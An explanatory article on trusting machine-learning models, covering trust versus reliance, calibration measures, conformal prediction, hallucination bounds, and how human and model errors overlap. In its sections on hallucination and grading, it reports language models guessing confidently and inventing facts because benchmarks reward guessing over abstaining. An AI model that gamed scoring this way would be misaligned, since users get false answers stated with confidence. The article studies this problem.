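# Trust in Machine-Learning Models: Whether They Know When They Are Uncertain and Whether They Err as People Do

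## What it means to trust a model

A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a case and returns an estimate of something its user does not yet know, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, whether a borrower will repay, or which answer to a question is right. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the program's rule from examples with known answers, called training data, instead of a person writing it by hand. Someone suffers the consequences when an estimate is wrong, and engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have long studied when people should act on such estimates and when they do.

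A clinician reading chest X-rays may see a model's diagnosis beside each one. The developers can tell her what share of the images held back from training the model labelled correctly. In *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classifiers, one model was 97.9% accurate on held-back X-rays of children in Guangzhou. The same model, unchanged, was 79.5% accurate on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it labelled about four in ten healthy chests as pneumonia.

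These rates imply that about half the images in the outside collection showed pneumonia and half were normal. On that mix, the model was right about 99% of the time when it answered "normal" and about 71% of the time when it answered "pneumonia". In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the same error rates would make only about one in five "pneumonia" answers correct. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how reliable each answer is or how that reliability changes with the share of patients who have pneumonia.

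The cases a model is used on can differ from those it was trained or tested on, which researchers call distribution shift. Hospitals, for example, differ in their scanners, imaging protocols and patients, including the share who are ill. Performance often drops as a result. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data. The drop is also larger for some kinds of cases than others. When one chest X-ray system went into use at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, many of the abnormal images it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* traces this to the training data, where only 0.46% of the examples had that label.

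The clinician may also see a confidence, the probability the model gives that its answer is correct. She would like it to drop when an image is unlike anything in the training data. It need not: *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, written for clinicians, warns that a system can go on making wrong predictions confidently after the context has changed. (Whether answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten is the matter of calibration.)

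### Lipton's senses of trust

Researchers often promise to make machine-learning models "trustworthy" without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished several meanings of trust. It might simply be the belief that a model will perform well, in which case, he pointed out, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and needs no explanation. Trust might also be a feeling, since a person can be more at ease with a model she understands even if the understanding serves no purpose.

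In a more demanding sense, trusting a model means being confident that it serves its users' real goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. Lipton's best example is a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively, so the pattern would have improved the model's score on further records from the same hospitals. But the model was trained only to predict deaths. If a hospital tried to prevent deaths by using the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive.

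Finally, to trust a model might be to feel comfortable handing over control to it. Lipton observed that this depends on "for which examples it is right" as well as how often it is right. With the X-ray model, the clinician could have stopped rereading the "normal" results on the outside images with little risk, but not the other results. Lipton also considered people's own mistakes. If a model errs where people also err, and is accurate where they are accurate, it may count as trustworthy in the sense that giving up control is not expected to make results worse. If it errs on cases that people get right, there may always be something to gain from keeping a person in charge. He gave no data for this, and both the reasoning and the facts need checking.

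*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model does well on certain groups of applicants and badly on the rest, a loan officer can use it even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. On this account, what people call trust in a model's correctness is access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

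### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to act on a model's output when a wrong output could harm them. Without this risk there is no trust to measure, and Jacovi and colleagues complain that many researchers ask people whether they trust a model on tasks where a wrong answer would not affect them. Trustworthiness is the set of model properties that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts the model. Reliance is the person's behavior, meaning whether they follow the model or override it.

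The distinction between trust and reliance is older than current AI. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an act. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to the act if circumstances allow. People can trust and rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the machine can do and changes when its capability changes.

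Some philosophers argue that the word "trust" does not apply to machines, because trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation. A model has neither, they say, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) respond that people treat AI systems as things that can be trusted, whatever the correct theory of trust is. Participants in one experiment they cite found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection has little force if trust is defined as willingness to act under risk, since people are plainly willing to take risks in relying on machines.

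Jacovi and colleagues add a condition on where trust comes from. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated behavior it can be counted on for, such as labeling X-rays correctly or treating two groups of applicants alike. Trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. If a user trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look polished, that trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent, because it would not change if the predictions got worse and the screens stayed the same. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and is then a good outcome. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making the model better or worse and measuring trust before and after.

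Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran something close to this test, but measured reliance rather than trust. In one experiment, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a text-based assistant built on a language model. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with some students and never with others. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the assistant with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

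So students' reliance on the assistant matched its quality only where they could check it. The 67% dropped a correct answer for a wrong one because they trusted the assistant. That trust was reasonable, and about as well founded as four conversations could make it, but the experimenters had arranged for the assistant's good record to mislead. Trust in a model can therefore be warranted even when relying on it in a particular case is a mistake.

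Appropriate reliance means following a model in the cases where it is right and overriding it in the cases where it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. In 20 of them, people answered first, then saw the model's advice, then answered again. The first answer matters because reliance is easier to detect when a person initially disagreed with the model, whereas someone who already agreed gives no sign of having relied on it.

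| Person's first answer | Model's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: follows the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate: overrides the model |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

A person who always follows the model gets every case in the upper half of the table right and every case in the lower half wrong. If the model is very accurate, her overall score will be high, even though she has not distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

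### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Many studies ask people how much they trust a model, but the answers are a poor guide to what people then do and can overstate or understate how much they rely on it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports an experiment in which an automated adviser grew more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Trust ratings did not change in either group, but people's use of the advice rose and fell with its quality. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI answers as shallow and prone to invention but still relied on them heavily. They described human experts more favorably but relied on them less.

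A correlation between trust and reliance can also mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). But within each of the three explanation conditions it reports, the correlation was negative, clearly so in two of them. The positive overall correlation probably reflects differences between the groups. If so, it is weak evidence on whether people who trust an AI more also rely on it more.

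People's ratings of their trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it, partly because of how trust is measured. Everett and colleagues note that the usual questionnaires mix questions about whether a system is reliable with questions about whether the respondent trusts it. Other factors affect whether people act on their trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters a good deal. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The students in the interviews faced social barriers to consulting an expert that they did not face with a chatbot. Finally, a rating covers the system as a whole, whereas people rely on it one case at a time, so someone who rates a system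 highly may follow every wrong answer it gives.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

A common proposal is to show people why a model gave its answer. Lipton distinguishes two ways to do this, one of which is transparency, or understanding the mechanism itself. A model can be transparent at several levels. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, or each input and parameter might have a plain meaning. It might also be possible to prove how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always settles on a single solution. Simple-looking models are not always transparent. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, becomes unreadable once it is deep enough. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights look easy to interpret, but their signs can change with the choice of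 inputs. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age.

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a prediction after it has been made, without necessarily showing the computation behind it. It may be a sentence of text, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Lipton remarks that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the workings of a brain. Developers can add such explanations to any model without giving up accuracy, but the explanations can be plausible and wrong. Lipton draws a comparison with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination. An explanation tuned to satisfy its audience may produce only the feeling of ease he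 described.

For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation therefore supports warranted trust only if the person understands how the model really reasons and that reasoning matches her idea of how the task should be done. A layperson who has no such idea about an expert task gains nothing from even a perfectly clear explanation. A record of good results can also warrant trust, but it is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The 97.9% from Guangzhou was good evidence about children there, but not necessarily about children elsewhere.

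The clinician still needs to know whether the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. Probability theory defines what a confidence figure can mean, tests against known answers show how well a given model's figures fit that meaning, and experiments show how people interpret them. She also needs to know whether the model makes mistakes where she would expect it to. Researchers can study this by comparing the errors of models and people case by case, and by watching whether users learn where a model fails. Finally, she needs to know whether an explanation helps her tell a good prediction from a bad one. To find out, researchers need to check the explanation against the model's actual computation and, separately, run experiments in which people decide with and without it. Records of systems in use and surveys of their users provide evidence on all three questions. This evidence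 comes from settings with real stakes, but usually with much less control over other influences.

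## What a calibrated model promises, and what it does not

No single case can show whether a confidence of 80% was right, since the diagnosis turns out either correct or incorrect. Only a run of cases can. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained the idea in 1982 with a weather forecaster: of the days on which she gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30%. For a model that answers questions, let $c$ be the confidence attached to an answer. The model is calibrated if

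$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives. The clinician can then read 0.80 on an X-ray to mean that four in five of the diagnoses with that figure are correct. Calibration promises nothing further about the X-ray in front of her.

### Measuring calibration

Few answers in a test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins in proportion to their size:

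$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. The absolute value hides the direction of the gap, so researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{conf} - \text{acc}$$

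A model that is too sure on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones can have an average overconfidence of zero, because the errors cancel, and still have a large ECE. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so ECE depends on where the researchers draw the bin boundaries.

A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's answers are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give two extreme cases. A model that got every answer wrong with 0% confidence would have an ECE of zero, while one that got every answer right with 0% confidence would have the largest ECE possible.

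The Brier score takes in more. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better.

### Three models that are right equally often

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with many possible answers. The models give identical answers, 800 of them correct, and differ only in their confidence.

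| Model | Confidence on 800 cases (760 right) | Confidence on the other 200 (40 right) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps a user with time to check 200 answers choose which ones to check. With A, she has to pick at random. She will find about 40 mistakes, and 20% of the remaining 800 answers will still be wrong. Model B singles out 200 answers that contain 160 of the mistakes, so once she has checked those, 5% of the rest are wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same point about a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Her forecasts are trivially calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

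What B has and A lacks is discrimination, and the Brier score splits in a way that shows it. Group the answers by the confidence $c_k$ they received, let $a_k$ be the share correct in each group, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

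The last term is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for all three models. It is irreducible only in the sense that changing the confidence figures cannot change it; a more accurate model would have a smaller last term. Model A has zero for the other two terms. For Model B, the discrimination term subtracts $0.8 \times 0.15^2 + 0.2 \times 0.60^2 = 0.09$, which lowers its score to 0.07.

Model C earns the same deduction as B because it sorts the cases into the same two groups, but its calibration error adds 0.073 to its score. Its answers at 0.80 are right one time in five. This fault is serious but easy to correct. Given enough cases with known answers, a developer can replace 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.80 with 0.20, which makes C identical to B. No such correction can improve A, because any rule that changes 0.80 to another number changes it on every case. Even before the correction, C scores slightly better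 than A, so a good Brier score does not guarantee that a user can take a model's confidence figures at face value.

The Brier score also has a property that many plausible alternatives lack. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the model states $r$. The expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $r = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, because nobody can improve her expected result by stating a probability she doesn't hold. Taking the plain distance between $r$ and the outcome breaks it. With $p = 0.8$, an honest 0.8 then costs 0.32 on average and a false claim of certainty costs only 0.20. Under the Brier score the same two statements cost 0.16 and 0.20. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what in fact happened. Developers minimise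 it, under the name of cross-entropy, in the first stage of training a language model.

### When to pass a case to a person

A calibrated confidence tells a user when to stop and check. Let a mistake cost $M$ and a review cost $R$, and suppose that the reviewer is never wrong. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of $(1-c)M$, and passing the case on costs $R$. She should pass it on when

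$$1 - c > \frac{R}{M}$$

that is, when the chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of a mistake. C. K. Chow analysed this trade between errors and rejected cases for recognition systems in 1970.

If a review costs \$10 and a mistake costs \$100, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 10%. Model B's user then reviews 200 cases and leaves 40 mistakes uncaught, for a total of \$6,000. Accepting every case would cost her \$20,000. Model A gives every case a 20% chance of error, so its user must review them all, for \$10,000.

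Under this rule, miscalibration costs the user money only when the threshold falls between the stated chance of error and the true one. At these prices C's user makes the same choices as B's, because C's stated chances of 1% and 20% fall on either side of the threshold, as B's 5% and 80% do. But if a review costs \$25, the threshold rises to 25%, and C's user also accepts the 200 answers rated at 20%, of which 160 are wrong. She pays \$20,000 in total, compared with \$9,000 for B's user.

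Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, passing a case on costs $R + eM$, and the condition becomes

$$(1 - c) - e > \frac{R}{M}$$

Review is now worth its price only if the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by the old threshold. The reviewer's error rate must be measured on the cases that reach her, where it can be far higher than her overall rate. Someone who is right on 85% of the 1,000 questions makes 150 mistakes. If all of them fell among B's 200 doubtful cases, she would be wrong on 75% of those cases and the model on 80%, so a \$10 review would no longer pay for itself.

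### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

A confidence of 0.20 can have two different causes. In one test by Michael and colleagues, a language model guesses the age at which someone will die, given only the person's sex and an age they have already reached, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance. The best possible guesses would fall within the stated range 56.8% of the time on average, and five "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, managed about 54%. Nearly all their misses came from the unpredictability of individual lives, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty.

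The other cause is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. These errors came from a missing fact rather than randomness, since a person's birthday is fixed once they are born.

The confidence figure doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance, but the difference matters when applying the abstention rule. A reviewer who can look up the birthday has an $e$ near zero, so sending her the case is worthwhile. If she has to guess a lifespan from the same two facts, she can do no better than the life tables, and the review adds almost nothing. The distinction depends on what information is available. With a medical history, some of what looked like chance in a lifespan would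 turn out to be ignorance.

### Conformal prediction

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities but offers no guarantee about the result. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, does offer a guarantee, and it works with any model, however bad its probabilities. It gives the user a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance, rather than a single answer with a confidence. The most common version works as follows.

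1. A developer trains the model and sets aside, say, 499 further cases with known diagnoses, which play no part in training.
2. For each of these she computes a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is high where the model gave the truth little weight.
3. She chooses an error rate, say 10%, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the 450th as a cut-off. With $n$ cases and an error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is score number $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
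4. For a new patient, she lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list holds every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. An X-ray with 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.30 for tuberculosis and 0.10 for a normal chest gets the first two.

The list contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the 499, its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 450 is 450/500. This argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 500 cases was equally likely beforehand. Even a poor model gets the same 90%, but its lists are too long to be useful, so discrimination matters here as much as it did for A and B.

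### Subgroups and distribution shift

Calibration and conformal guarantees both hold only on average. Model A is calibrated over all 1,000 questions, but on the 200 that B picks out, it gives a confidence of 0.80 and is right 20% of the time. Anyone whose questions all came from that group would find A far too confident, and the ECE over the full test would not show it. Similarly, a hospital's conformal lists could contain the true diagnosis for 90% of 1,000 patients overall, but for 92% of the 900 adults and only 72% of the 100 children.

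A developer can calibrate the model or compute a cut-off separately for each group, but she has to know which groups matter and have enough cases with known answers in each. The number of cases per group shrinks quickly as she combines age with sex, hospital and type of scanner, and no finite sample can support a guarantee for every group one might define. Each patient belongs to many groups at once, so we can't tell from "90%" alone which group's average applies.

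Distribution shift can make model A miscalibrated because it gives both groups of questions the same confidence. If the mix of questions moves from 80/20 to half and half, A's accuracy falls to 57.5% while its confidence stays at 0.80. Model B stays calibrated, because its answers at 0.95 and at 0.20 are as reliable as before and only the proportion of each has changed. It would not stay calibrated if the groups themselves changed, for example if a new scanner made the easy cases hard. The pneumonia classifier's figures would also change if the disease became more or less common. A confidence of 0.71 on each "pneumonia" answer would have been calibrated on the outside X-rays, but far too high in a clinic where few patients are ill.

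The guarantee of conformal prediction depends on a new patient being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it can fail when the patient comes from a different population. Neither method detects this shift by itself. A developer can detect it by collecting new cases with known answers, but these are scarce in places where a model is new.

### Calibration and invented facts

Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem that seems to show a conflict between calibration and truth in language models, but they use a different definition of calibration. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write. They call it calibrated if statements it writes with a given frequency appear about as often in the language it learned from, regardless of how confident the model is in an answer once it has written it.

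Their subject is arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would let a reader work out. Suppose that half the lunches in the training data appear there exactly once. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good takes the share of once-seen items in a sample as an estimate of how much is still unseen, so about half of any further lunch reports would be new. A calibrated model must then put about half of its probability on lunches outside its training data. It can't tell which of those happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true. So about half of its lunch reports will be inventions. Their simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability over the choice of training data, is

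$$\text{invented share} \;\ge\; \text{once-seen share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. The bound assumes training data free of errors, so bad data can't be the explanation.

The third term limits where the bound is useful. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels almost any lower limit. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper reduces the corresponding term to 2/364, in a version of the bound that also covers models that answer questions and can validly reply "I don't know." If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

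The paper derives this from a more general comparison between writing statements and judging them. It takes an even mix of true statements and random falsehoods, and counts a statement as judged "valid" if the model's probability of writing it exceeds one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus a correction for miscalibration. The factor of two arises because falsehoods make up only half the mix, so a falsehood above the cut-off adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the judging error rate. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model judges little better than chance, so false output is common.

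Training that reaches a minimum of the logarithmic score leaves little miscalibration of this sort, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would lower the score. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, checked the theorem in controlled simulations. The rate of invented statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. When they deliberately spoiled the calibration by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the rate halved in some cases.

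The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is stronger than the result. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in their sense, though it could still attach perfectly calibrated confidence to its answers. The theorem doesn't explain why models make up references, because published articles are mentioned many times. It also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

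### Grading that rewards guessing

Even if models can abstain, they often don't. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame the way benchmarks are scored. Nearly all give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right, even a birthday picked at random, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. In terms of the abstention rule, declining loses the same one point as a mistake, so $R/M = 1$, a threshold that the chance of error can never exceed.

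The argument is arithmetically sound. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that it applies most strongly to multiple-choice questions, where even a random pick has a fair chance of being right. With open answers, a guess helps only if the model has some information about the answer. The claim about benchmarks is also correct. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a rubric under which "I don't know" may score below a helpful reply that contains invented facts.

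A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much scoring by accuracy alone can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

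Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty $L$ for wrong answers in the question itself. A right answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, and 90% for 9. In the 2026 paper they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking the safeguard looked harmful. Grok 4's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 36%. With the penalty stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty level. The result at a penalty of zero deserves less weight, because there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

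This shows that marking can make a useful safeguard look like a drop in performance. Training experiments give better evidence on whether marking caused the models to guess in the first place. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small language model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a one-point penalty for errors and everything else the same, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it declined every puzzle.

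On competition mathematics, with a larger model, the one-point penalty cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of right ones, particularly in larger models.

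Telling an already trained model the penalty for wrong answers works less well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points, and most abstained on under 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong one time in ten averages about −9 a question, while abstaining would score 0. The four models in the 2026 test abstained more as the stated penalty rose, perhaps because they were newer or because it is easier to recognise that an obscure fact is unknown than to notice a slip in reasoning. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

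Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can only continue text in a plausible way. It cannot withhold output, they say, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is rather than knowledge. In their view, rewards can change a model's style but never give it a basis for knowing when to abstain, and only an external checker can stop it from inventing facts. They cite their earlier experiments, in which a checker that compared claims with a structured store of facts blocked every false answer.

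The puzzle results count against the strong form of this claim. "I don't know" is a piece of text, and a transformer with no checker learned to produce it mostly where its answers would have been wrong. A user who needs to know which answers to check does not have to settle whether that amounts to knowledge of its own ignorance. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim about complete elimination has better support, since errors remained in the mathematics test even at a penalty of 10. But their checker succeeds for the same reason as the database that replies "I don't know" to everything else, and it can verify only what its store of facts covers.

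A more modest objection is that new marking would fix only part of the problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that models would still need training aimed at honesty. Wei Xing, writing in *The Conversation*, points to commercial pressure, because users want confident answers and working out how sure a model is takes extra computation. Both points are compatible with the argument about grading, which identifies one incentive among several. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and lost some accuracy by doing so, which is evidence that a developer can resist the grading incentive under the existing rules.

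## Why it matters whether a model errs where people err

Two models can be equally accurate and well calibrated but fail on different patients. By Lipton's reasoning, handing control to a model should not make outcomes worse on average if it errs only where people err, but human supervision may always be worth keeping if the model also errs where people are right.

Suppose a clinician and a model read the same 1,000 X-rays, answer yes or no to whether the patient has pneumonia, and each get 100 wrong. Their errors may fall on the same 100 X-rays, overlap only as much as chance would produce, or not overlap at all.

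| Errors | Both right | Only model wrong | Only clinician wrong | Both wrong | Errors after full handover | Fewest errors if they work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Independent | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| None shared | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In every row, the model and the clinician would each make 100 errors working alone. Handing over to the model therefore doesn't increase the total number of errors, even when the model fails on patients she would have diagnosed correctly. The number of model errors she could correct by staying involved varies by row, from none if their errors are the same, to up to 90 if their errors are independent, and up to 100 if they share none. Lipton's "cost" makes sense only as the loss of these corrections.

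Read that way, the first half of his claim is sound. A model that errs only where the clinician errs is at least as good as she is on every single case, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat it. The second half needs a condition, because the corrections are available only if someone knows whom to believe. With independent errors, the two disagree on 180 cases, and each is right on 90 of them. If the clinician settles a share $q$ of these disagreements correctly, the total number of errors is

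$$10 + 180(1-q)$$

Suppose a doctor and a model each get a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong for 100 patients, but only 10 of those patients are the same, so they disagree about 180. If the doctor settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, 100 errors remain, as many as either makes alone. If she settles three in four correctly, 55 remain. She could also order a CT scan for all 180 patients, so the disagreement is useful even if neither she nor the model can tell who is right. If the two made the same errors, they would never disagree, and she would have no sign of which 100 diagnoses were wrong.

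The overlap in errors also affects how much confidence a clinician should take from a model's agreement. When the two agree, they are right 90% of the time if their errors are the same, 98.8% if their errors are independent, and always if they share none. A clinician who wrongly treats the model as an independent second opinion will therefore be far too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this mistake mathematically and calls it correlation neglect. In its model, advice helps if it draws mostly on information the person lacks. If the overlap in information is moderate, advice from a weak system makes her decisions worse because she counts the shared evidence twice, and only a stronger system makes up for this. If the overlap is high, advising her is never the best arrangement, and it is better to let her decide alone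 until the system is good enough to decide alone.

### Error consistency

Two people who are each 90% accurate will agree on most cases simply because both are usually right, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted one from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, and called the result error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

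Observed agreement is the share of cases on which two decision makers are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent, $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. For the clinician and the model, chance agreement is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$.

- Same errors: $\kappa = (1 - 0.82)/0.18 = 1$
- Independent errors: $\kappa = (0.82 - 0.82)/0.18 = 0$
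- No shared errors: $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.82)/0.18 \approx -0.11$

A high κ makes handover easy but human review pointless. A κ near zero makes review valuable, but it also means that the model will fail on X-rays the clinician finds easy and has no reason to look at twice. Developers can't fully have both easy handover and valuable review. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) notice the same conflict, writing that an adviser should be as independent of human judgment as possible, whereas scientists who model human vision want a program that resembles people. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) suggests a compromise: make the model most accurate on the cases where its user is likely to accept its answer, so that its mistakes fall where the user is already inclined to check.

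### When a person and a model together beat both

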